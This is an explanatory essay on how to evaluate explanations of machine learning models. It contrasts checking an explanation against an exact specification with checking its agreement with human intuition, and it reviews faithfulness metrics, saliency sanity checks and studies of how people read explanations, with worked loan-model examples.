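# Judging explanations of machine learning models: checking against a specification or agreement with human intuition

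## What an explanation of a model is, and two ways to judge it

A machine learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to data. It takes an input, such as the details on a loan application, and returns an output, such as a probability of repayment. In supervised learning, the most common setting, the computer fits a function f to pairs of past inputs and known outcomes. The aim is for its output f(x) to be close to the true outcome y for new inputs too. The values that describe an input, such as age, income and account balance, are its features. A large model may contain billions of adjustable numbers, and a bank clerk couldn't tell from reading them why one applicant got a loan and another did not.

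Explainable AI is the field that tries to close this gap. In this field, an explanation is any account someone offers of why a model behaves as it does, such as a sentence, a list of scores, a picture, a program, or a proof. One way to judge an explanation is to ask whether some stated procedure could show it to be wrong, and then run that procedure. Another is to ask whether it makes sense to the people who read it. Both tests are reasonable, but the result of one is poor evidence about the result of the other.

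### One refusal, explained six ways

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that refuses a loan to a 32-year-old woman who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. As a made-up formula for the bank's model, suppose it adds her income to twice her balance, both in thousands of dollars, ignores her age, and approves the loan if the total reaches 78. Her total is 50 + 2 × 4 = 58, so the model refuses the loan.

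A feature attribution gives each feature a score for its importance to the output. For a model that is a weighted sum, one common method multiplies each feature's weight by the applicant's value minus the average value. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) write this as φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* If the average applicant earns $60,000 and has a balance of $12,000, income scores 1 × (50 − 60) = −10, the balance scores 2 × (4 − 12) = −16, and age scores 0. The scores add up to −26, which is her total minus the average applicant's 84.

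A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. With $14,000 in the account, the total would have been 50 + 28 = 78, and the loan would have been approved. An income of $70,000 would also have led to approval. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell brought this form into the debate about automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They point out that several counterfactuals can hold at once and that the smallest change is not always the most helpful to report.

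A rationale is a selected part of the input, offered as the basis of the output. Rationales suit text best. If the application came with a letter, for example, the rationale might be the sentence about a lost job.

If the bank had used hundreds of decision trees instead of a sum, "income plus twice the balance" might still have served as a simple stand-in for the real model for applicants near this one. LIME, a widely used tool, builds such a stand-in by running the real model on many inputs close to the case at hand and fitting a simple model to the outputs.

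Researchers may offer a circuit as an explanation of a neural network, where a circuit is a part of the network that they say carries out a particular task. In a loan network, the circuit might be a few units that compare savings with debts. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, studies a circuit in a small language model that picks the closing quotation mark to match the opening one.

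Finally, an explanation can be plain text, such as "We declined your application because your savings are too low." A second model trained to write explanations may have produced that sentence, and its explanations need not have any connection to the calculation that led to the refusal.

Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, divides the subject into transparency (how the model works) and post hoc explanation (what else we can learn from it), and describes three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. It has algorithmic transparency if people understand the training procedure, for instance if they can prove that it reaches a single solution. The toy loan formula has all three. A weighted sum over thousands of engineered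 features is not simulatable, though people still call linear models interpretable. Even small linear models can mislead. Lipton notes that the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Post hoc explanations include text, visualisations, accounts of a single prediction, and similar past cases. Lipton found that the literature had mostly avoided the question of what makes a post hoc explanation correct, sometimes by asking people which explanation they preferred.

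### Plausibility and faithfulness

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) observed that researchers largely evaluated interpretability by a standard of "you'll know it when you see it". They considered human approval a fair first check, which they call face validity, because explanations are for people. But agreeing that decision trees and sparse linear models are both interpretable doesn't show which is more interpretable, or whether a doctor and a loan officer need the same thing from an explanation.

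In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) supplied the terms that much of the field now uses. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Their standard example of plausibility without faithfulness is a text generator trained on explanations that people wrote. It learns to produce similar explanations, but nothing in its training ties them to the model's calculation. The case that worries them most is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and acts on that explanation in the belief that it is the model's actual basis.

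Two of their rules follow from the definitions. People should not rate faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. Evaluators also should not score explanations against reasons that humans have marked as correct, because the model may not have relied on the reasons it should have. Both procedures measure plausibility. The definition of faithfulness is itself imprecise, since "true reasoning process" has no agreed meaning for a neural network and researchers have proposed several competing formulas for it.

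The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also separates the two properties. Its report *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) says that a system should supply an explanation, that the explanation should be "meaningful" (its intended audience understands it) and have "explanation accuracy" (it correctly reflects how the system reached its output), and that the system should operate only within its knowledge limits. Accuracy is a separate principle because a system could meet the first two and still give false explanations. The report also acknowledges that meaningfulness and accuracy are in tension, since a full technical account may be too hard for its audience to follow, while a short one leaves out details.

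### What a specification can govern

A specification is an exact statement of what must hold and for which inputs, so that anyone can check whether a claim is true without relying on taste. For example, Somani's work on quotation marks specifies the set of prompts, the two candidate outputs (a single or a double mark), which changes to a prompt count as irrelevant, and what it means to delete a connection (set its contribution to zero). Changing any of these changes the claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the more general point that anyone testing an explanation has to declare the set of interventions or questions used, because a different set can give a different answer.

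Specifications can govern three things, and confusing them causes a lot of trouble. One is the relation between the explanation and the model. For example, a line of arithmetic confirms that the explanation "With $14,000 in the account, approved" is true of the toy formula.

Another is what the model ought to do. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) imagines Nora, who earns $40,000 and whose mortgage application an algorithm turns down. One explanation is that she would have received the loan if she earned $60,000, and another is that she would have received it if she were not Latina. (The paper later challenges counterfactuals about race, partly because it is unclear who a non-Latina but otherwise identical Nora would be.) Both explanations could be true of the same model, which would then be breaking a rule against discrimination. A bank that gave Nora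 only the explanation about income would be telling her the truth but hiding the discrimination. *Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) attributes this risk to counterfactuals in general, because they list only some of the factors behind a decision and the omitted factors may include the biased ones.

The remaining subject is the world, including whether a larger balance makes this applicant more likely to repay. The counterfactual does not answer that question. Lipton observes that people seeking credit can improve their debt ratio by asking for larger credit lines while spending as before, which raises their score without making them safer borrowers. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) warn in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that users of such advice usually assume it will change the real outcome along with the model's output, and that current methods give them no reason to assume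 this. Wachter and colleagues acknowledged from the start that their counterfactuals describe what a system "believes", which might include that Capricorns are trustworthy. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) state in *Explanation Beyond Intuition* that a model can be fully explained and still be wrong.

Chen and colleagues ran experiments in which the better explanation depends on whether the aim is to explain the model or the world. They used Shapley values, a game theory rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. Applied to a model, the rule treats features as players and measures how much each one shifts the expected output when it becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) had already shown that this rule can give several different answers for one model, depending on how it uses the model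 and the training data. Chen and colleagues compared an "interventional" version, which breaks the correlations between known and unknown features, with an "observational" version, which keeps them.

The difference shows in a linear model trained on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model did not use body mass index, so the interventional version gave that feature no importance. The observational version gave it some, because body mass index is correlated with features the model did use. The observational result is wrong as a description of the model, but it may still be a good hint about what predicts death.

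They then tried both versions on two tasks. With data from an online lender, they changed each applicant's features to the average value one at a time, starting with the most important, and measured the predicted risk of default. The risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. With gene measurements from leukaemia patients, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000 and looked for those genes in the rankings. The observational version recovered more of them. Neither result is surprising, and the loan test measures only the model's output, so it was bound to favour the version that describes the model. The experiments are still useful because they show that nobody can say which attribution is correct without first saying what it is supposed to be correct about.

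Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need explanations where the problem itself is incompletely specified. People want explanations of a loan model, but not of a postal-code sorter, because no one can write down everything that "fair" requires. Explanations can still be judged against a specification, because they make claims about what the model does, and those claims can be exact even when there is no complete specification of what the model ought to do. A complete specification of that second kind would make the explanation unnecessary. Without one, a person needs exact claims, such as "changing only the ethnicity entry reverses the decision", to apply a notion of fairness that nobody has formalised.

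### The two tests

Under the specification test, an explanation is checkable if it includes a definite claim, a specification of what the claim means and where it holds, and a procedure (a proof, a computation or an experiment) that could refute the claim. It passes if the claim survives the procedure. An explanation can therefore fail because its claim is false or because it makes no claim definite enough to be false. Merry and colleagues think that many attribution scores fail for the second reason, since a list of numbers alone is not a hypothesis about the model, though it may be evidence for one.

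An explanation passes the intuition test if it convinces a given audience or matches the reasons that audience would have given. Evaluators apply the test by collecting ratings, having people choose between pairs of explanations, or measuring overlap with reasons that people have marked. The result depends as much on the audience as on the explanation, so radiologists and patients may well disagree about the same explanation.

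Both tests can be applied to any explanation, whether it is a proof or a friendly sentence. A study with human subjects does not always apply the intuition test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, defines the utility of an explanation as the probability that people correctly predict the model's output with the explanation, minus the same probability without it. This measure compares people's predictions with the model's actual output and gives no credit for liking the explanation. Checking a claim against a specification can also depend partly on human judgment. Merry and colleagues call a claim verifiable if there is a method for settling it that the intended audience accepts as adequate. They rightly note that mathematicians and doctors accept different kinds of evidence, but an audience can accept a bad method. The requirement that the method be able to refute the claim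 guards against that.

An explanation can pass both tests, either one alone, or neither. Wachter and colleagues give a loan counterfactual that passes both, in which an applicant with an income of £30,000 a year would have succeeded with £45,000. Anyone with access to the model can rerun it on the altered input, and people find the form natural. But the rerun checks only that one input. Günther and colleagues point out that the loan applicant in their example will assume that saving more than the suggested amount also works, and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older. Both assumptions are safe for the toy formula, but either can fail for a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees), and she cannot know which kind of model the bank uses.

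Lipton describes a model, built by Caruana and colleagues to predict death from pneumonia, that assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma. This finding passes the specification test, because changing the asthma entry and rerunning the model would confirm it, but it fails the intuition test, because doctors would expect the reverse. The likely cause was that asthmatic patients had received more aggressive treatment. Someone who accepted only explanations that sounded right would have rejected this one and missed the warning that using the model to decide who gets urgent care could harm the asthmatic patients it rated as lower risk.

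Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the other two combinations with an invented system that highlights words in a text as the basis for its output. When the output is correct, the system highlights random content words. These look sensible but have nothing to do with the calculation, so they pass only the intuition test. When the output is wrong, the system highlights random punctuation marks, which are neither convincing nor accurate and so fail both tests. Although every highlight misrepresents the model by design, people using the system would make better decisions, because they could tell correct outputs from errors by how sensible the highlights looked.

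## Agreement with human intuition

Researchers who say that an explanation agrees with human intuition may have measured how much it overlaps with reasons people marked in advance, how convincing people say it is, or how well people predict the model after reading it. These measures can give different results for the same explanation, and few papers test explanations on people. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched the literature with a librarian and found 18,254 papers with keywords about explainability or interpretability, of which only 128 (0.7%) reported a study with human subjects. Some of the others probably didn't need one, because not every paper on the subject makes a claim about what people understand, but an author who makes that claim without testing it on people is reporting a personal impression.

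### Three measures of agreement

To measure overlap, annotators mark the words in a text, or outline the object in a picture, that they think justify the correct answer. A program then compares their marks with the explanation. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, describes the underlying expectation as "The model focuses on what a human would focus on". *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (2025) lists the usual scores. Suppose annotators mark six words in a loan applicant's letter and an explanation highlights eight, including four of those six. Precision, the share of highlighted words that annotators also marked, is 4/8 = 0.50. Recall, the share of marked words that were also highlighted, is 4/6 = 0.67. The F1 score, which combines the two, is 0.57. Intersection over union, the number of shared words divided by the number marked or highlighted, is 4/10 = 0.40.

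Overlap scores are calculated without using the model, so someone could swap in a different model, keep the highlights, and get the same scores. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) notes that overlap scores in general rely on human knowledge that is independent of the model. Overlap can still be informative if one already trusts the method that produced the explanation, but then it measures something else. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) relays a warning that checking whether an explanation "looks reasonable" tests how good the model is and does not show whether the explanation is faithful.

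People can rate explanations by scoring them on a scale or by choosing between two. These ratings are simpler to collect, but people give them without seeing the calculation that the explanation describes.

Most experiments use "simulatability" to mean how much an explanation improves a person's predictions of the model's output. Lipton uses the word in a stricter sense. In forward simulation, the person sees a new input and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, as Hase and Bansal ran it in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicts the output for an altered version of that input.

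Hase and Bansal tested 32 students on two neural networks. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. They compared five kinds of explanation, including LIME and a "prototype" method that shows the most similar known case. The students predicted the models' outputs on the same items before and after seeing explanations, so that any improvement came from the explanations. In the forward test, the students saw explanations only for examples that weren't test items, because an explanation of a test item can give away the answer. The model was wrong on half the items, so students couldn't do well just by guessing the correct answer.

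The 2,166 responses gave clear evidence for very few methods. Only two of twenty comparisons were significant, and chance alone would produce about one. LIME raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on the income data, and prototypes raised it by 9.5 points in the counterfactual tests. Hase and Bansal advise caution about both results because the margins of error were wide.

The students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" A composite of several methods got some of the highest ratings, but it raised accuracy on the income data by only a third of a point. On the film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, so there could still be a modest link between ratings and usefulness. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic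 Evaluation Framework* (2024) treats a positive correlation between simulatability and people's judgements of usefulness as established, and on that basis replaces the human predictor with a trained model. Because the evidence is mixed, ratings shouldn't replace a prediction test.

A simulatability test is partly a check against a specification, because predictions are scored against the model's actual outputs. If an explanation wrongly implies that savings don't affect a loan model's decisions, readers who believe it will make wrong predictions when savings change. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor must be a person or a language model acting as judge.

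The score also depends on the reader. Some of Hase and Bansal's students found it hard to remember what they had learned from the explained examples. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants who could edit texts and watch the model's outputs and explanations change still predicted new outputs only slightly better than chance. Explanations didn't help even when the model was linear. The weights of a linear model accurately describe its calculation, so a poor score doesn't show that an explanation is false. A false explanation can also score well. If it names income but the model really uses the account balance, readers will still predict well when the two rise and fall together in the test items.

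### The argument from incomplete goals

The best argument for judging explanations by intuition builds on Doshi-Velez and Kim's point that people ask for explanations when they can't fully specify what they want from a model. With a full specification, they could verify the model directly. On this argument, wherever people need explanations, there is no specification to check against, so they have to rely on human judgement.

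Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need explanations when the statement of a problem is incomplete, and this is mostly right. They distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty that engineers can quantify and reason about, such as uncertainty about a missile's position. When a problem is incomplete, something is missing from its statement. For example, a scientist can't say in advance what would count as knowledge, and a clinical system may aim to control cholesterol without considering whether patients will stick to the treatment. But people also ask for explanations when the goal is perfectly clear. An engineer whose model fails an exact test wants to know why it failed, and a rejected applicant wants to know what to change.

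A full specification might not make explanations unnecessary. Doshi-Velez and Kim support the opposite view with research on fairness and privacy, where formal criteria led to rigorous work "without the need for interpretability". But people can write a specification they can't verify. For example, the rule "No two applicants who differ only in ethnicity get different decisions" is exact, though nobody can test every pair of applicants on a model with hundreds of features. An explanation showing that ethnicity and its proxies never enter the calculation would establish that the model follows the rule, and for that purpose it would only have to be true, whether or not it matched human intuition. Doshi-Velez and Kim's own reasons for wanting explanations include cases where listing every input and output is infeasible, and cases where two fully specified goals, such as privacy and accurate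 prediction, conflict.

The conclusion goes wrong by running together what a model ought to do, which human judgement has to settle, and what the model does. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, give this distinction an exact form. (They are a different group from the Chen and colleagues who compared Shapley values.) They define three functions:

- f, the true answer for each input
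- g, the model's answer for each input
- z, the model's error, which is 1 where f(x) ≠ g(x) and 0 elsewhere

A claim about g need not mention f or z, so people can test it without having specified the model's goals.

Chen, Feng and colleagues also prove that explanations computed from the model alone, as most are, can't replace a person's intuitions about the task. Their first theorem is that such an explanation can improve a person's understanding of g even if the person knows nothing about the task. The second is that, once the person has seen the model's prediction, the explanation can't improve their understanding of f or z unless they bring intuitions about the task, because an explanation derived from g contains no information about the truth beyond what g already contains. Chen and colleagues imagine an alien who doesn't know any human language and is shown that a model labeled an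 article "sports" because of the word "basketball". The alien can learn how the model behaves, but can't tell whether the article is really about sports.

The second theorem assumes that the model's output is the best prediction it could make from its own information. That is a strong assumption for a large network, which may well compute something useful that never reaches its output. Still, the theorem is persuasive about ordinary cases. Someone who knows that race shouldn't be used to predict reoffending can spot a suspect prediction when an explanation lists race among the factors the model used. But the explanation has to be accurate, because if the model used race and the explanation leaves it out, the same sound intuition will lead that person to trust the prediction.

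One experiment shows how strongly intuition affects whether people agree with a model. Researchers asked 242 people to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000, given the person's age and education, a made-up prediction, and a made-up explanation of which feature mattered most. For 106 participants, the researchers relabelled the features "A" and "B", which left them little basis for using intuition. Those participants agreed with the prediction 70.64% of the time, compared with 54.32% for those who saw the real names.

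Of the participants who saw real names, 70 held both of the expected intuitions, that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. When the prediction and the explanation fitted these intuitions, they agreed 90.71% of the time. Agreement was 25.00% when the prediction went against what education would suggest and the explanation named age, and 22.14% when the prediction contradicted the feature the explanation named. Most of that drop probably didn't come from the explanations, since these participants would have rejected the predictions anyway, as Chen, Feng and colleagues acknowledge. A cleaner comparison keeps the predictions the same and changes only the named feature, from education to age. Agreement then fell from 90.71% to 83.57%, a difference of ten answers out of 140. So people agreed somewhat more often when the explanation fitted their expectations. The study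 had no true incomes to compare with, so it can't show whether that extra agreement was deserved.

### Explanation as a human practice

Another argument for relying on human intuition is that people normally accept explanations from one another without guarantees of correctness. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) make this argument in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, and add that explanations which are both completely faithful and readable are probably out of reach. They call an explanation successful if it leaves a person with a coherent mental model, meaning a picture of the system that further observations of its behaviour don't contradict. Their definition doesn't explicitly include correctness. If a contradiction appears, the person can revise the picture and ask again, so they don't count it as a failure.

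The folk concepts in the title are the categories people ordinarily use to make sense of behaviour. The paper's example is a self-driving car that hits a wall. Debris on the camera led the software to read a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h, and at that speed a hidden bump threw the car off the road. People understand the crash through the software's internal representation (a limit of 50 km/h), the causes of that representation (the sign, the camera and the debris), an external cause that didn't affect it (the bump), and a contrast case (the same drive with a clean camera).

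If an explanation leaves out one of these parts, people guess it. Suppose a model rates the review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive and the explanation highlights "Mexican". Readers can't tell whether the model is treating the word as a country or as a kind of food, so they don't know whether to compare it with "Indian" or with "fish". Even a perfectly accurate highlight could leave them wrong about how the model will rate the next review, which is a good reason to study how people read explanations.

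Coherence, as Jacovi and colleagues define it, is not a good reason to use intuition as the test, because it is already close to a check. The model's later behaviour can contradict a person's picture of the model, even if that picture feels natural. Jacovi and colleagues treat simulatability as a narrower version of coherence, in which only the model's final decisions can contradict the picture. They leave it to society or regulators to decide how many observations, and of what kind, a person must make before calling the picture coherent, and deciding that means writing most of a specification.

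On their own, people tend to put very little effort into checking explanations. *Sensible AI* (2022) applies the work of the organisational theorist Karl Weick, who held that people making sense of events need a good story more than an accurate one. Once they have a plausible explanation, they aren't inclined to look for the accurate one. For instance, a radiologist whose model relies on a spurious pattern might not try to interpret its heat map accurately. If Weick is right, that is a reason to give people explanations that someone has already checked. Jacovi and Goldberg draw a similar conclusion in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020). They argue that the person asking wants to understand the decision process, not to be persuaded that the decision was right, so a system designed to be plausible works against the person it serves.

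*Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) defends a more moderate position, that a useful explanation needs a minimum of both faithfulness and intelligibility, and that it must be plausible to be intelligible. The last claim seems too strong. The pneumonia model's finding about asthma was implausible to doctors but easy to understand, which is why it could serve as a warning. An explanation has to use ideas its readers already have, but its conclusion can still surprise them.

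People's preferences among explanations are also a poor guide to which ones they can use. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, recruited 600 people for six experiments and kept the 452 who passed their screening. Participants saw facts about an alien, a short list of rules about its preferences or treatments, and a recommendation, and had to say whether the recommendation followed from the rules. The experiments used aliens so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge.

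Each extra line of rules added more than three seconds to the response time and lowered the rating, but most kinds of complexity had little effect on accuracy. Narayanan and colleagues had expected people to do better when a rule defined a new term, such as "windy", than when it repeated the full condition every time. With defined terms, people took 12 to 15 seconds longer and seemed to like the rules less, but they were no more or less accurate. In the medical version, accuracy was slightly higher when the rules defined more new terms. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed and had removed those who failed the practice questions, so people in a hurry might make more mistakes. The rules did not come from a real model, and the study tested which forms of explanation people can follow, not whether the content is true.

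### Convincing pictures that do not depend on the model

A saliency map is a picture that shows which parts of an image mattered most to a model's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Other methods modify the gradient. Guided Backpropagation, for example, sets negative values to zero as it works back through the network.

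In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what the model has learned. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the maps at each stage. Maps from plain gradients changed, as they should, but those from Guided Backpropagation and a related method, Guided GradCAM, did not.

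Two further methods, including one that multiplies each pixel by its gradient, still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had scrambled many layers, although a correlation that took account of positive and negative signs fell to zero almost at once. The outline remained because the score for a pixel is xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ, where xᵢ is the pixel's value and S is the model's output score, so a pixel with value zero scores zero whatever the weights are. For the same reason, the shape of a handwritten digit on a black background will show through even when the network is random.

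Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised the wrong answers and did no better than chance on new images, yet Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. An edge detector, which uses no model, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps. A person looking for a sensible picture would have approved of all of these. The test caught a failure that visual inspection could miss, because a map that stays the same can't be explaining what the model learned. However, a map that changes may still be wrong.

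In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested whether training models to have plausible explanations achieves both properties. They used pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added shortcuts, such as a coloured patch in the corner that matched the correct class up to 95% of the time. They also added a guidance term to the usual training objective, so the model minimised prediction error + λ × guidance, where λ sets how much the guidance counts. Two kinds of guidance acted on the explanation, either by penalising importance outside the clothing or by matching the saliency map to the clothing's outline. Another kind, called Sufficiency, acted on the data by also training the model on images with everything except the clothing blanked out.

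They measured plausibility as the share of total importance that fell inside the outline. To measure fidelity (their word for faithfulness), they blanked out pixels in two runs, the first starting with the most important pixels and the second with the least important. If an explanation is faithful, the prediction should change early in the first run and later in the second. The score is Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) × ((n − i + 1)/n)³ over n steps, where Mᵢ is 1 if the prediction is still unchanged after step i of the first run and 0 otherwise, and Lᵢ is the same for the second run. The cubed term gives the early steps the most weight.

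Guidance on explanations raised plausibility by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Sufficiency raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points, with smaller gains in plausibility. Fidelity did not consistently rise with plausibility or accuracy, increasing for some gradient-based maps but falling in many other cases.

Combining all the kinds of guidance on images with the 95% patch made the model more accurate when the patch no longer matched the class. The model also relied more on the clothing, and its maps shifted towards the clothing. But fidelity fell across the explanation methods. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the guidance changed the explanations more than it changed the model, which was still partly sensitive to the patch. Before the guidance, a map that highlighted the patch could look wrong and still be highly faithful. They read the result as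 a case of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it.

The images were synthetic, and blanking out pixels is only one way to test fidelity. Dembinsky and colleagues also accept that guidance on explanations can work when the human marks have a sound causal basis. They expect the same problem to matter more for language models, whose written reasons can persuade people without revealing what produced the output.

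### Right for a reason no expert would give

The hardest case for both tests is a model that gets the right answer for reasons an expert would reject. Chen, Feng and colleagues discuss a model for detecting fake hotel reviews that treated the word "Chicago" as an important sign of a fake. Paid writers had produced the fake reviews in its data, which were about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a hotel stay are less likely to mention details such as the street or neighbourhood. Chen, Feng and colleagues also use "Chicago" as an example of a word that people know a model shouldn't use, and so rightly suspect an error. It is reasonable both to accept the word as a sign of a fake in this data and to suspect an error.

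Annotators looking for signs of deception would probably mark gushing praise and not the city name, "Chicago". The true explanation, which highlights "Chicago", would then get an overlap score of zero, and a false one that highlighted the praise would score higher. People would probably also rate the false explanation higher. A simulatability test would be fairer, because readers who knew that the model relied on "Chicago" could predict its outputs more accurately, even if they found this odd.

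The claim about the model is easy to check by replacing "Chicago" with a street name in a few hundred reviews and counting how often the output changes. Whether the model has found a real sign of lying is a question about the world, and the possible answers lead to different predictions. If the signal is an accident of how researchers collected these reviews, it should disappear in Chicago reviews from another source. If liars avoid specifics, fake reviews of Boston hotels should name Boston and leave out the streets. Even then, the model might fail on Boston reviews because it learned the word "Chicago" and not the general pattern.

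Intuition still contributes a great deal. A person had to think of the idea that liars leave out details, and no check on the model would have produced it. Chen, Feng and colleagues call this expanding human intuition, and they recommend telling people how accurate the model is when it relies on a given feature (for example, that it is right 90% of the time when "Chicago" is important). An expert's suspicion is also a good reason to run the tests. The coloured patch in Dembinsky and colleagues' images would look just as strange as "Chicago" to someone reading an explanation, and there the suspicion would be correct. Strangeness alone doesn't show whether a feature is a discovery or a shortcut, so someone has to test the model on data where the two would give different results.

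## Faithfulness to the model, and why it has to be specified

The claim that a model relies on the word "Chicago" to spot fake reviews is definite enough to test, but a highlight on that word is not. If a method highlights "Chicago" in a review that the model labels fake, this could mean that the word alone is enough for that label, or that the label would change without the word. Either can be true while the other is false. Requiring an explanation to be faithful doesn't determine which of these claims to check, and researchers have chosen differently when writing their metrics.

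### Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, gave each reading of a highlight its own formula. Write s(x) for the probability that the model gives to its original output when it sees the whole input x. R is the rationale, x_R is the input with everything except R deleted, and x∖R is the input with only R deleted. Then:

- sufficiency = s(x) − s(x_R)
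- comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x∖R)

A good rationale has a low sufficiency score, because the model's confidence falls little when it is given the rationale alone, and a high comprehensiveness score, because its confidence falls a lot when the rationale is removed. If a method scores every word instead of selecting a passage, DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words as rationales and average the results.

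Infidelity applies to feature attributions. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as

INFD(φ) = E[(φᵀI − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²]

Here φ is the list of importance scores, one per feature, and I is a random change that the evaluator subtracts from the input. The term φᵀI multiplies each feature's score by the change in that feature and adds up the results, giving the change in output that the explanation predicts. The actual change is s(x) − s(x − I). E averages the squared difference between the two over all the changes the evaluator chose to consider, so zero is a perfect result.

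The toy loan formula (income plus twice the balance, in thousands of dollars) illustrates this, with the applicant's total in place of a probability. Her income is 50 and her balance is 4. If the change I lowers her income by 5 and her balance by 1, her total falls by 7, from 58 to 51. Scores of 1 for income and 2 for the balance predict this drop exactly (1 × 5 + 2 × 1 = 7), and they are also exact for every other I. Scores of 1 and 1 predict a drop of 6, for a squared error of 1.

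The attribution worked out earlier for this applicant, −10 for income and −16 for the balance, predicts −66 and has a squared error of 5,329. The scores were calculated correctly, but they divide up the gap between her total and the average applicant's, while infidelity in this form requires rates of change. Dividing each score by her distance from the average (−10 and −8) gives those rates, 1 and 2. Yeh and colleagues therefore advise against comparing the two kinds of score.

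The choice of I also determines which method has the lowest infidelity. Yeh and colleagues proved that if I is a vanishingly small change to one feature at a time, that method is the gradient. If I sets one feature at a time to zero, the feature scores with the lowest infidelity, multiplied by the input, equal those of occlusion, a method that removes each feature and records the drop in output. If I covers groups of features, with a particular weighting by group size, the feature scores with the lowest infidelity, again multiplied by the input, equal Shapley values. They present this as a way to unify existing methods and design new ones.

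### A disagreement with nothing hidden

Suppose a model gives its output a score of 0.9 when features a, b and c are all present. The score is 0.8 with a alone, 0.5 with b alone, 0.4 with a and c, and 0.7 with b and c. Someone wants a one-feature rationale and has to choose between a and b.

Keeping only a lowers the score by 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, and keeping only b lowers it by 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so a ranks higher on sufficiency. Deleting a leaves b and c and lowers the score by 0.2, while deleting b leaves a and c and lowers it by 0.5, so b ranks higher on comprehensiveness. The rankings differ because c interacts with the other features. Feature a is strong evidence by itself, but adding c to it halves the score, which recovers only when b is also present.

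*XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, makes the common point that evaluation is hard because in most cases the true attributions are unknown, so no metric shows a method's absolute quality. This can't be the only reason, because in this example anyone can see every score that either formula uses and still can't say whether a or b is the faithful explanation. Knowing more about the model wouldn't help, since no one has decided what the explanation claims.

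The example relies on an odd feature that sometimes lowers the score, but the metrics can disagree without one. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that all three metrics can contradict one another on a model whose score never falls when a feature is added. With scores rescaled so that the full input scores 1, removing one of the model's four features lowers the score by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 or 0.05, depending on the feature. They compare three attributions and use the two highest-scoring features of each as its rationale.

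| Attribution to the four features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Each of the three attributions is the best on one metric. The one that perfectly predicts each single-feature drop is the worst on the other two metrics.

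### How metrics disagree in practice

DeYoung and colleagues called the best way to measure faithfulness an open question, and their results support this. They compared gradients with attention weights, which a network calculates to set how much each word contributes to a later step. Gradients did better on comprehensiveness in all seven of their text datasets, while attention did better on sufficiency in five, by small margins of at most 0.015. LIME did better than both methods on both measures in six datasets, so the metrics don't always conflict.

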